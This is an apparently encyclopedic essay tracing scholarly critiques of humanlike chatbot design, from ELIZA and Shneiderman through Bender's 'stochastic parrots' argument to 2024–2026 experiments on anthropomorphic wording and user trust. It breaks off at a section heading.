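# AI ethics scholars' critique of humanlike chatbot design

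## The first chatbots and Shneiderman's case against humanlike interfaces, 1966 to 2022

Since the 1980s, some scholars have argued against building or describing computers as though they were people. The best known are Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies user interfaces, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender's co-authors include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen. These scholars mainly argue that humanlike framing misleads users about what a system can do, so that they trust it too much, and that it shifts responsibility from the people who build and sell the system to the machine. Bender and Inie (2026) make both arguments in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, writing that such language promotes "misplaced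 trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization" and lets developers avoid accountability for what their systems produce.

Either claim can be true without the other. A user may know that a chatbot is software and still blame the software for a bad answer, or may greatly overrate it and still hold the company liable.

Anthropomorphism is a person's attribution of human qualities, such as thought or feeling, to something that is not human. It happens in the user's mind, and the critics mostly object to what provokes it. Humanlike design means features of a system that invite anthropomorphism, such as a personal name, the word "I" or an expression of sympathy. Humanlike description means words about a system that credit it with human qualities, such as "thinks", "hallucinates" or "assistant". Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, drew this distinction for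 an experiment on trust. They sorted humanlike wording into four overlapping classes: words that present the machine as a thinker ("believe"), as an independent actor ("choose") or as a party to a conversation ("tell"), and words taken from biology ("neurons"). The distinction matters in practice because a company decides whether its chatbot uses "I", while journalists, politicians and copy-editors have a large say in whether the public reads that the chatbot "thinks".

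### ELIZA and the wishful mnemonic

ELIZA is often described as the first chatbot, or program that holds a conversation. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT as a platform for research into human-machine conversation and did not intend to invent the chatbot.

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a simple mechanism. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, favored higher-ranked ones, and tried the templates listed for that keyword. For example, given "It seems that you hate me", a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me" splits the sentence into four parts, the third of which is "hate". A second rule removes the opening words and inserts the third part into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure does not depend on the meaning of "hate". When the program found no keyword, it printed a content-free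 remark or went back to an earlier sentence.

Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who tends to repeat a patient's statements back. When a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", the program printed "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". He chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum insisted that this assumption comes from the patient. He called the knowledge and insight that people credit to their partner "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

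IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* recounts that people wanted privacy when they confided in Weizenbaum's program. Weizenbaum later described adults who conversed with it "as if it were a person". It shocked him how easily a keyword list and some templates could draw out personal confidences. He had expected the program to lose its magic once its rules were plainly explained. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* follows his later career as a public critic of AI.

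Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, thought researchers were fooling themselves in much the same way as ELIZA's users, who were more or less laypeople. In a 1976 passage that Bender and Inie quote as a forerunner of their own argument, he attacked "wishful mnemonics", the hopeful names that programmers gave to pieces of code. A researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be proved, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised naming the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding. He was objecting to humanlike description, as Bender and Inie do, but his complaint is milder because it leaves open that a program might one day deserve such a name.

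### Shneiderman's argument

In an essay for the January 1993 issue of the magazine IEEE Software, Shneiderman wrote that ordinary users need a clear idea of what each action will do. They also need to be able to repeat a sequence that worked, recover easily from errors and adjust the interface to suit themselves. He argued that machines that pass for intelligent do worse on all of this, since users often don't know what the machine will do next. He cited usability studies at Maryland, without figures, to show that people want a feeling of mastery. He thought most users would like to end the day with a sense of accomplishment, not with the sense that a machine "magically did their job for them".

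Shneiderman's next objection is that designers who think of the computer as an intelligent butler will try to build a butler, and will overlook tasks that no human has ever been able to do. In support, he cited the historian of technology Lewis Mumford, who wrote in 1934 that the least effective kind of machine is the "realistic mechanical imitation of a man or another animal". Shneiderman gives an example in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*. One team working on a rescue robot converted its video into text messages about what the robot was "seeing", although the video itself would have given the operators more detail, and sooner.

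Another charge is that a humanlike interface hides what the machine can and cannot do. Friedman and Kahn's *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992) collected the more telling early examples from other people's research. David Rumelhart and Donald Norman taught beginners to use a text editor by telling them that it was like a secretary. The beginners wrongly concluded that the editor would know whether they meant a string of characters as text or as a command. In a simulated nuclear plant failure, operators expected an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, to "know" about faults in the cooling system without being told, even though they had received instruction on the program's limits. Both examples illustrate the charge well, but as Friedman and Kahn report them, neither includes a comparison with a plainer presentation, so we cannot tell how much of the error came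 from the human analogy.

Shneiderman also had what he called a basic philosophical objection. He told Shook (1998), in the Forbes interview *Banks that chat and other irrelevancies*, that computers have "no more intelligence than a wooden pencil", repeating a line from the 1993 essay. He also argued that people who confuse the way they treat machines with the way they treat people may end up treating people like machines. A reader can reject this objection and still accept his arguments about control and design, which do not depend on any view of machine intelligence.

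Shneiderman proposed direct manipulation instead, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users act on visible objects and see the result at once. His criteria were rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and feedback within about a tenth of a second. FilmFinder, a program from his laboratory, displayed some 1,500 films as points on a chart of year against popularity. Users dragged sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and the titles appeared once fewer than 25 remained. A similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases showed odd lines that looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a batch of drug arrests from a single day in one county. He doubted that anyone could have programmed a software assistant to anticipate such a pattern.

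He also cited products that had disappointed in the market. By 1998 his list included talking cars, talking cash registers, talking bank machines, Microsoft's cartoon-like interface BOB and a kiosk called Postal Buddy. A chatty bank machine may seem cute at first, he told Forbes, but "the second time it's just an annoying distraction". He did not expect speech interaction ever to come into wide use, and offered to bet one per cent of his net worth against one per cent of Bill Gates's that it would not. *The HAL 9000 is a Bad Idea* (1998), a press release for the CHI 98 conference on human-computer interaction, records his view that such products failed because they deny users a sense of control.

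Later evidence has weakened this part of the case. The interface researcher Jakob Nielsen (2026) graded his own 1990s forecasts in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, and his biggest success was predicting language as the primary interface. *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 exchange between Shneiderman and the researcher Michael Muller, cites the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, which both use "I", as successes for humanlike design. Muller suspected that people reject chatbots that give poor service, whatever pronoun the chatbots use. Poor service seems the likelier explanation for much of the 1990s list too. But good sales don't refute the claim that humanlike design misleads people, since a product can sell partly because its buyers overrate it.

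### Who gets the blame

Shneiderman collected newspaper headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", which he thought absolved the human operators. He worried that users who believe a machine is intelligent will feel less responsible for failures. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn had given this worry a philosophical basis the year before. They argued that only something with intentions, beliefs and desires can bear moral responsibility, that human intentions cause human actions, and that computers, "as we can conceive of them today", cannot have intentions. They concluded that only humans are morally responsible for what computers do.

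The third step rests on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for matching symbols, without understanding any of them. Searle's argument was disputed at the time, as Friedman and Kahn acknowledged, and it still is. Their design advice largely does not depend on it, because people can agree that a company should answer for its product without agreeing on whether the product has a mind.

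Friedman and Kahn saw two ways in which design can distort this picture. A system can reduce its users to mechanical roles, so that they stop seeing themselves as responsible. Or, as with humanlike interfaces, it can pose as an agent by appearing to have its own intentions and desires, and users may then put some of the blame on it. They too proposed direct manipulation as the remedy. When a user drags the picture of a file onto the picture of a trash can, it is clear that the user threw the file away.

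Friedman and Kahn's most worrying example, however, had no humanlike features. It was APACHE, a computer model for deciding when to withdraw life support from intensive-care patients. Even if hospitals used it only for advice, the two argued, a good record could give its recommendations such authority that doctors would follow them almost automatically. So people can hand over responsibility to a system that has no name or face and doesn't call itself "I". Some of Shneiderman's later examples are also about automation, and they lend little support to the narrower complaint about humanlike design. *Human Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), an article that preceded the book, cited fatal self-driving-car accidents and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as evidence against designs that put autonomy first.

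In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) examined whether people really blame computers or only talk as if they do. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian research university for an hour and a half each. The students considered two computer errors, one in which a medical system gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one in which a hiring system rejected a qualified worker. The interviewers varied how much say a human had in the process, from none to an expert in charge.

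| What the students judged | Share |
|---|---|
| Computers can make decisions | 79% |
| Computers can have intentions | 45% |
| At least one of the two | 83% |
| The computer was to blame for the error (average across the cases) | 21% |

It is striking that a fifth of the trained students would blame the computer, but their reasons make the result less so. Nearly all the justifications for blaming the computer (96 per cent) referred to its part in the chain of events that led to harm. When students blamed people, 80 per cent of the justifications referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Some students may have meant little more than that the computer was a cause of the harm. Every student who thought that computers make decisions also thought that they make them differently from humans. The sample was small and all male. The study shows that some people blame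 computers, but it did not compare humanlike systems with plain ones, so it does not show whether humanlike design makes people blame them more.

Friedman and Millett concluded that a system should make clear that "a (human) who -- and not a (computer) what" is responsible. Shneiderman was still giving much the same advice in 2023, when he reworded a refusal by the chatbot model GPT-4 to name its maker, OpenAI. In his 2022 book, he praises the US Air Force for changing its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles, arguing that the new name shows who is in charge. He writes that users "should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates", but he objects to designers who take the metaphor literally.

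### Politeness to computers, and the debate with Maes

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, had meanwhile found evidence that plain design might not end anthropomorphism. In the first experiment of *Are people polite to computers?*, 30 people worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on paper, or on an identical machine. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly, much as people give kinder evaluations to someone who asks about their own performance. A second experiment, with another 30 people and talking computers, had the same result. Participants in this line of research firmly denied that they were being polite. Nass and colleagues took such findings to mean that the social rules between humans carry over to computers, and Reeves and Nass's book *The Media Equation* (1996) extends the conclusion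 to television and other media.

Text on a screen was enough to prompt a social response in these experiments, so removing a chatbot's name and "I" will probably not eliminate that response entirely. But politeness is very different from misplaced trust, and the experiments did not measure how much a humanlike feature adds to a response people have anyway. Nor do they show that designers should encourage the response. Shneiderman used the name "Nass's fallacy" for the inference that because many people are willing to respond socially to robots, robots should be social. He complained that Nass had never checked whether some other design would perform better, and was pleased to find that Nass later wrote, with Victoria Groom, that "robots fail as teammates".

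Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory made the best-known challenge to Shneiderman in two public debates in 1997, excerpted in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Maes built software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act without waiting for a command. One of them negotiated prices for second-hand CDs on its owner's behalf. She argued that the web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen, that its new users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She said, as an example, that she would not want to repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job.

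This is a serious answer to the claim that users always want control, but it is hardly a defence of humanlike design, and Maes did not offer it as one. She said that most agents had no human features and that the most successful were "pretty much invisible". Shneiderman read out an older passage of hers about agents that would appear as "living entities on the screen", and said he preferred the new Pattie Maes. He also conceded that software could adapt out of sight if the part users see stays predictable. Maes had picked tasks in which mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm, so her examples don't tell us much about medicine or aviation.

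Shneiderman and Maes came closest to a real disagreement over responsibility. Shneiderman held that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines it. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but could not see why the problem was peculiar to agents "as opposed to software in general". Neither produced evidence, but Shneiderman added an anecdote to the published version of the debate. Maes had teased him that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During the debate a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took photographs with that camera, and almost all came out blurred because he did not know that it focused on a small area in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for designing it poorly.

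## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the argument that fluent text misleads readers, from 2020

Shneiderman criticized programs with an obviously limited command of language. By 2020, software could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, and Emily Bender gave the critique a new basis in linguistics. She argued that fluent text misleads people because of how they understand language, so a system can mislead them even if it has no name or face.

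A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in a huge collection of writing. To make a chatbot, developers usually then train the model further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. Bender's first paper on the subject covers only prediction, and much of the later dispute depends on that restriction.

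### The octopus test

In the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They objected to papers and press reports that credited models such as Google's BERT with "understanding" or "comprehension".

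The argument depends on its definitions of form, intent and meaning. Linguistic form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to convey, and it concerns something outside language. For example, a person who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I made up of the pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding e means working back from it to i.

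The conventional meaning lies between the expression and the speaker's intent, and it stays the same in every context. Someone who hears that a photographer wanted a guest to "do a Napoleon" knows by convention only that the phrase refers to a French emperor, and needs to know the situation to understand that the guest should tuck a hand into their coat. A language model's training data contains a vast number of expressions but neither the intents nor the conventional meanings that go with them. Bender and Koller concluded that the model therefore can't learn how expressions pair with meanings.

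Bender and Koller's thought experiment puts an octopus in the model's place. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, because such messages mostly have a social purpose and only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus does not know what a coconut is, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages, and A may well accept this. Finally, a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail at this point. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, returned "You're not going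 to get away with this!" when they tried the question on it.

Bender and Koller also gave two stricter examples, which involve no bear and require no ingenuity. In the first, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the second, a model trained on English text and separately on unlabelled photographs has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests are unfair, and their point was that nothing in the training prepares a model for them.

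They also limited the claim to systems trained only to predict strings of text. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from data that pairs text with photographs or records whether a conversation succeeded. They also allowed that Java unit tests, which state in code what a program should output for a given input, could give a suitably equipped learner partial access to what the code does. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) examined such clues mathematically. The clues are enough to recover relations such as sameness of meaning if each expression always has the same value, but they can fall short if the value varies with context, as it does in ordinary speech.

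The octopus story makes a claim about what a system can learn in principle, but it also predicts behavior. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, summarizes the prediction as that complicated questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was. This prediction has held up poorly. In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. The same year, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers without error when given a few examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible answers to questions about bears.

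The claim about principle can survive this, because Bender and Koller's definition of understanding requires more than a right answer. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticized other researchers for citing the claim as a finding about how well particular models perform. One paper used the claim to motivate a new training technique, even though the technique still trained the model on form alone. The criticism is fair, but Bender and Koller caused some of the confusion by linking a claim about principle to a story in which the octopus's lack of understanding is exposed.

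### The argument of 2021

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied the theory to readers. The other contributors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose name appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Most of the paper is about other matters, such as energy use, cost and bias in training data. Its argument about fluent text is short:

1. People understand language by working out what somebody means by it. Even with an unknown writer, they build a partial picture of who the writer is and what the two of them both know.
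2. People do this with any fluent text in a language they speak, and they take it that some person or organization is accountable for what it says.
3. A language model has no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind.
4. The coherence that readers perceive in its text is therefore an illusion, which their own understanding of language produces.
5. Such text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it, so readers who treat it as somebody's word may come to harm.

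The famous phrase follows the fourth step. A language model, the paper says, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning, or in short a stochastic parrot. ("Stochastic" means governed by probability.)

Bender and colleagues turn to design at the end of the paper, warning that applications that believably mimic humans bring a risk of extreme harm. They write, "Work on synthetic human behavior is a bright line in ethical AI development". In the rest of the sentence, they ask developers to understand and model the effects in order to block foreseeable harm, which is milder than the prohibition the quoted words seem to imply.

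The paper's most vivid real case is a machine translation error. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The case shows how readily people act on fluent output, but the software wasn't imitating a person and, as the paper acknowledges, the post had a human author who meant to communicate something. The paper also describes a scenario closer to its argument, though still a forecast in 2021, in which extremists use GPT-3 to fill a message board with invented sympathizers so that recruits feel they have company.

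The first two premises are fairly well supported. Linguists had studied the reader's part in conversation for decades, and ELIZA's users had shown that even a simple program can prompt people to read meaning into its text. The third premise is controversial, and the fourth depends on it entirely. Readers supply much of the meaning of human writing too, so their contribution shows that the coherence is an illusion only if the model means nothing by its text.

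A footnote suggests that communicative intent can also be judged by whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the text. A company could largely meet this condition by taking responsibility for the accuracy of its chatbot's output, without changing the model.

### Whether likening machines to people demeans people

After the paper came out, people often asked Bender how they could know that she was not a stochastic parrot. She decided not to have conversations with anyone who would not take her humanity as an axiom. The question also led her to argue, in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (Bender, 2024), that likening machines to people demeans people. She defines dehumanization broadly, as failing to perceive someone as fully human, acting in a way that expresses or implies this, or being subjected to such acts. Her first example is the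 metaphor of the brain as a computer and the computer as a brain. Following Baria and Cross, she holds that these metaphors make the mind seem less complex than it is and the computer wiser than it is.

Bender criticizes Blaise Agüera y Arcas most harshly. He cited Helen Keller's writings to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts, and that language models might therefore form them too. Bender objects that this likens Deafblind people, because of their disability, to something patently not human.

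Keller had touch and a teacher, so her case does not show that a system can do without every sense, even if no single sense is necessary.

Several of her other examples, such as software that supposedly detects criminality from photographs, would be just as objectionable with a plain interface. Her example of hidden labor bears most directly on humanlike design. A chatbot that appears to answer from its own knowledge hides the people who labelled its data and rated its output, and crowdwork platforms show those people to clients only as ID numbers.

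Bender (2026), in a lecture also called *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, cited a 1985 remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He thought that talking about machines as if they were people goes together with talking about people as if they were mechanisms, and gave the example of educationists who reduced teaching to building conditioned reflexes. Shneiderman had a similar worry. But none of the three offers evidence that one habit causes the other, and the influence could run the opposite way, since a person who already regards the brain as a kind of computer will find it natural to write that a computer thinks. Comparing people to machines in one respect also doesn't have to demean them, as when someone calls the heart a pump.

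### Do the models understand anything?

Many current models no longer fit the third premise's description. Developers train them on images paired with text and reward them for answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. By Bender and Koller's account, data of this kind could teach a model some aspects of meaning. The 2020 argument does not cover such models.

Other work casts doubt on the premise even for models that learn from text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words, map onto the embeddings of vision models precisely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. If text and pictures share a structure, a learner in the example of the dogs might be able to match them up without labels. But if finding the map takes known pairs of words and pictures, those pairs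 supply the link that the octopus lacked.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is more cautious about such findings. He describes an experiment in which the words for similar colors produced similar patterns of activity inside text-only models, so the patterns modestly but measurably mirrored the relations between the colors. He points out that such resemblances are easy to find, since almost any structure resembles some other. A resemblance counts as representation only if the system uses it and that use explains why the system succeeds at a task. Cells in a rat's brain that mirror the layout of its surroundings may qualify, because the rat seems to use them to plan a route. It is harder to see how a model that only takes in and puts out text could have the right sort of task, but Williams takes the possibility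 seriously.

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has found structures that models use when they write. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave a version of Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a candidate for the last word. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This result is hard to reconcile with the Stochastic Parrots paper's claim that language models stitch text together "haphazardly". It is weaker evidence against the paper's claim that they do so "without any reference to meaning", because the experiment shows that the model planned a word but does not show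 that it connected the word to actual rabbits.

Some philosophical objections target the form of the argument. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) charges that arguments like the octopus test collapse into dualism, the view that mind is separate from matter. That seems unfair to Bender and Koller, who allow that a machine could learn meaning from the right data. Alex Grzankowski and colleagues make a better case in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They find that describing how a model produces its text is not enough to explain away its apparent beliefs. A description in terms of next-token prediction may be true and still leave room for one in terms of beliefs, much as an account of neurons does for people. They would allow talk of a model's knowledge or beliefs in an undemanding sense, but urge much more caution about consciousness.

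Bender has since made stronger claims than the 2020 paper did. In a November 2024 lecture, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that a language model's correct output "is just by chance" and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. That comparison conflicts with Bender and Koller's earlier statement that models learn a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications".

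Taken literally, the remark was wrong in 2024, and the mathematical results of 2026 refute it completely. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. One AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has a certificate from the proof checker Lean and that human experts have gone through it. Luck is not a serious explanation, because a long proof fails if any necessary step fails.

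Bender can be read more charitably as meaning that next-word prediction does not aim at truth and produces true and false sentences by the same process. This is a reasonable claim about pure prediction, but less so about systems whose training rewards correct answers. Even on this reading, "by chance" is the wrong phrase, because a thermometer's readings are not right by chance even though it has no idea of heat.

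However, the proofs do not refute the third premise outright. Mathematics is unusually well suited to manipulating form, which is why Lean can check a proof, presumably without understanding it. A correct proof is also not evidence that the system that produced it intended to communicate anything.

### The replies of 2026, and Dawkins on Claude

In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the 2021 paper, Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy" and points to updates that Mitchell and Bender both published that year. Mitchell's, from March, is titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. She explains that the phrase applies to language models and not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them. She writes that models do not play back their training text word for word, but reproduce short stretches that are probable continuations of what came before. She also presents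 the phrase as a guard against the mistake of experiencing something humanlike in a system's output and then making assumptions about how it works, using concepts such as thought that were made for describing other things.

On Mitchell's account, the phrase does not describe, as a whole, a chatbot that can search the web, run code and check its own answers. This limits where the phrase applies, since many people now use such chatbots. Bender instead denies, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies.

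In her May update, Bender maintains that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis. If so, no benchmark score or proof can refute it, because it describes how the text is produced rather than its quality. But then it also cannot predict that models will fail at anything, and critics who use it to dismiss a result are claiming more than it supports. Part of the description also remains open to evidence. Whether a model works "without any reference to meaning" depends on what happens inside it and on what counts as reference, and Williams and the interpretability researchers address those points.

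The essays about Claude that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published in May 2026 illustrate the disagreement. According to the 2021 account, any impression of a mind that Dawkins or anyone else gets from Claude's replies comes from the habits described in the first two premises. Scientific training doesn't prevent this, because everyone who can read has those habits. Bender's opponents can accept this and still deny that it shows the impression to be false, since people correctly attribute minds to one another through much the same habits. Anyone could read ELIZA's rules and see that they contained no sympathy, but nobody can yet read Claude's workings in that way.

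What a chatbot writes about itself is weak evidence of whether it has an inner life. Its training text is full of people describing their inner lives, so it would probably produce similar descriptions either way. The critics' warning holds on this point, even if their conclusion about Claude is mistaken.

### How much of the design critique needs the third premise

The claim that the coherence of a chatbot's text is an illusion depends on the premise that language models do not represent the world and use those representations, and so does a blanket ban on words such as "understands". If models do represent some of the world and use what they represent, "the model knows that Paris is in France" may be a fair summary in an undemanding sense, and an interface that gives that impression is not misleading on that point.

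The objection to chatbots expressing feelings depends on a narrower assumption, that the system has no such feelings. A chatbot that writes "I was so sorry to hear that" misleads its user if it feels no sorrow, however well it represents geography or chemistry. Critics don't need the octopus thought experiment to make this objection, and *Deflating Deflationism* gives them some support for treating feelings as a harder case than knowledge.

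The point about accountability does not depend on what models understand. Readers assume that fluent text comes from someone who will answer for it, and even a model that understood every sentence would not be a person they could hold accountable. The point about over-reliance does not depend on understanding either. Researchers can measure whether people trust a chatbot too much by comparing how accurate it is with how accurate people think it is, without settling any question about meaning. A model may understand a good deal of medicine and still give a wrong dose in the same confident prose as a right one.

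The "bright line" also still holds, and it is arguably more pressing with better models, because they imitate people more convincingly. But if the third premise is false, a plainly designed chatbot that kept telling users it understood nothing might lead them to ignore answers they had good reason to accept.

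## Experiments on whether humanlike design misleads users, 2024 to 2026

Researchers usually test the critics' claim about trust by giving some people a humanlike system and others a plainer one, then comparing the groups. The results depend a good deal on what they measure. A humanlike design may make a chatbot seem more human without increasing trust, or increase trust without leading people to accept more of its mistakes.

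### The design cues

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, list the ways a reply can sound human. It can contain opinions, sympathy, an apology that accepts blame, a mention of food or family, or the word "I". A synthetic voice adds an accent, a tone and sometimes hesitations such as "um". Google built hesitations into Duplex, a system for making phone calls, and these led people to believe they were talking to a human. The interface can add a first name, a portrait or animated dots that suggest the program is thinking. Abercrombie and colleagues hold that no single cue makes a system humanlike.

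In their worked example, a user asks whether the chatbot loves the feeling of sun on its skin. In the original reply, the chatbot denies having a body or emotions, but it speaks in the first person and adds, "I understand that many people enjoy" the sensation. The rewritten reply says that "generative language models" lack a body and that "the data used to develop this model suggests" that many people enjoy the sun. The new version is stiffer but clearer about where the information comes from. Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, would have chatbots avoid referring to themselves at all, printing "Could you please rephrase that" instead of "I misunderstood your question".

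DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, examined 395 real outputs that somebody had described as humanlike or harmful, and sorted the expressions in them into 19 types. Some are blatant, such as "Please don't hate me" from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Others, such as admitting an error or hedging with "not quite sure", are hard to avoid in a helpful reply. Hedges count because they suggest that the system can judge its own limits, but DeVrio and colleagues point out that they may also stop people from relying on wrong answers. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, list 17 behaviors and give "I see" as an example of embodiment. By these standards almost any fluent reply contains something humanlike, and designers can't learn from a catalogue which cues affect users.

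Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how often chatbots show 14 humanlike behaviors. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, and other models labelled the replies. First-person pronouns and validation of the user each appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Most of the behaviors tended to appear first in the second turn or later, so testing single replies would miss many of them. The researchers chose opening questions that invite humanlike replies, such as one about the chatbot's childhood, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. In a separate experiment with 1,101 people, those who talked to a chatbot version with many of these behaviors perceived it as more humanlike than those who talked to a version with few.

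### The critics' own test

Bender helped Inie and colleagues run an experiment on humanlike product descriptions, and its main result did not support the critics. The researchers wrote short pitches for 16 fictitious products in eight pairs. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in each pair described in humanlike wording and the other in plain wording, with the wording assigned at random. For instance, an assistant called Cameron was either "powered by artificial intelligence" or "powered by automatic pattern matching". Participants then said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

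For personal trust, they chose the humanlike version 2,544 times and the plain version 2,441 times, or 51 per cent against 49. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven (p = .14). The split on better output was almost identical, at 2,529 to 2,439. These are informative null results, because with so many choices the margin of error on the 51 per cent is only about 1.4 points. (That figure treats every choice as independent, although each person made several.)

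The overall figure doesn't show some differences between products. The table shows how often people chose the first product in each pair, based on the study's counts for personal trust. When the first product had humanlike wording, the second had plain wording, and vice versa.

| Product pair | Chose the first when its wording was humanlike | Chose the first when its wording was plain |
|---|---|---|
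| Recommender systems | 70% | 58% |
| Personal assistants | 66% | 55% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 58% | 58% |
| Drones | 44% | 51% |
| Legal recommendations | 47% | 50% |
| Online health diagnoses | 48% | 48% |
| AI tutors | 51% | 52% |
| Assisted shopping | 21% | 19% |

Humanlike wording helped the recommender systems and the personal assistants (p = .004 for each pair), and both results remain significant after a correction for testing eight pairs. Results for both pairs tended in the same direction in a second round, which used a different class of humanlike words. With the drones, people preferred the plain wording in the first round but not in the second.

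Inie and colleagues report another exception, in which people preferred one legal product, Judy, in plain wording and its rival, JurisDecide, in humanlike wording. This is probably due to chance in the random assignment, which produced that combination 346 times and the reverse only 274 times. That imbalance is enough to produce the result.

Age was the only personal characteristic linked to the choices, and the link was barely significant (p = .048). People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred humanlike descriptions, while those over 65 strongly preferred plain ones. The groups had only 26 and 37 members, and it is hard to see why preferences would reverse at 66.

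The study's larger weakness is that a forced choice does not measure how much anyone trusts either product. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the one they distrusted less. Participants also didn't use a working system, so they had no wrong answers to accept or reject. Their comments did show that plain wording can mislead. One participant read "weighted networks", the substitute for "neural networks", and concluded that the product would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks.

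### Perceived humanness and trust in working chatbots

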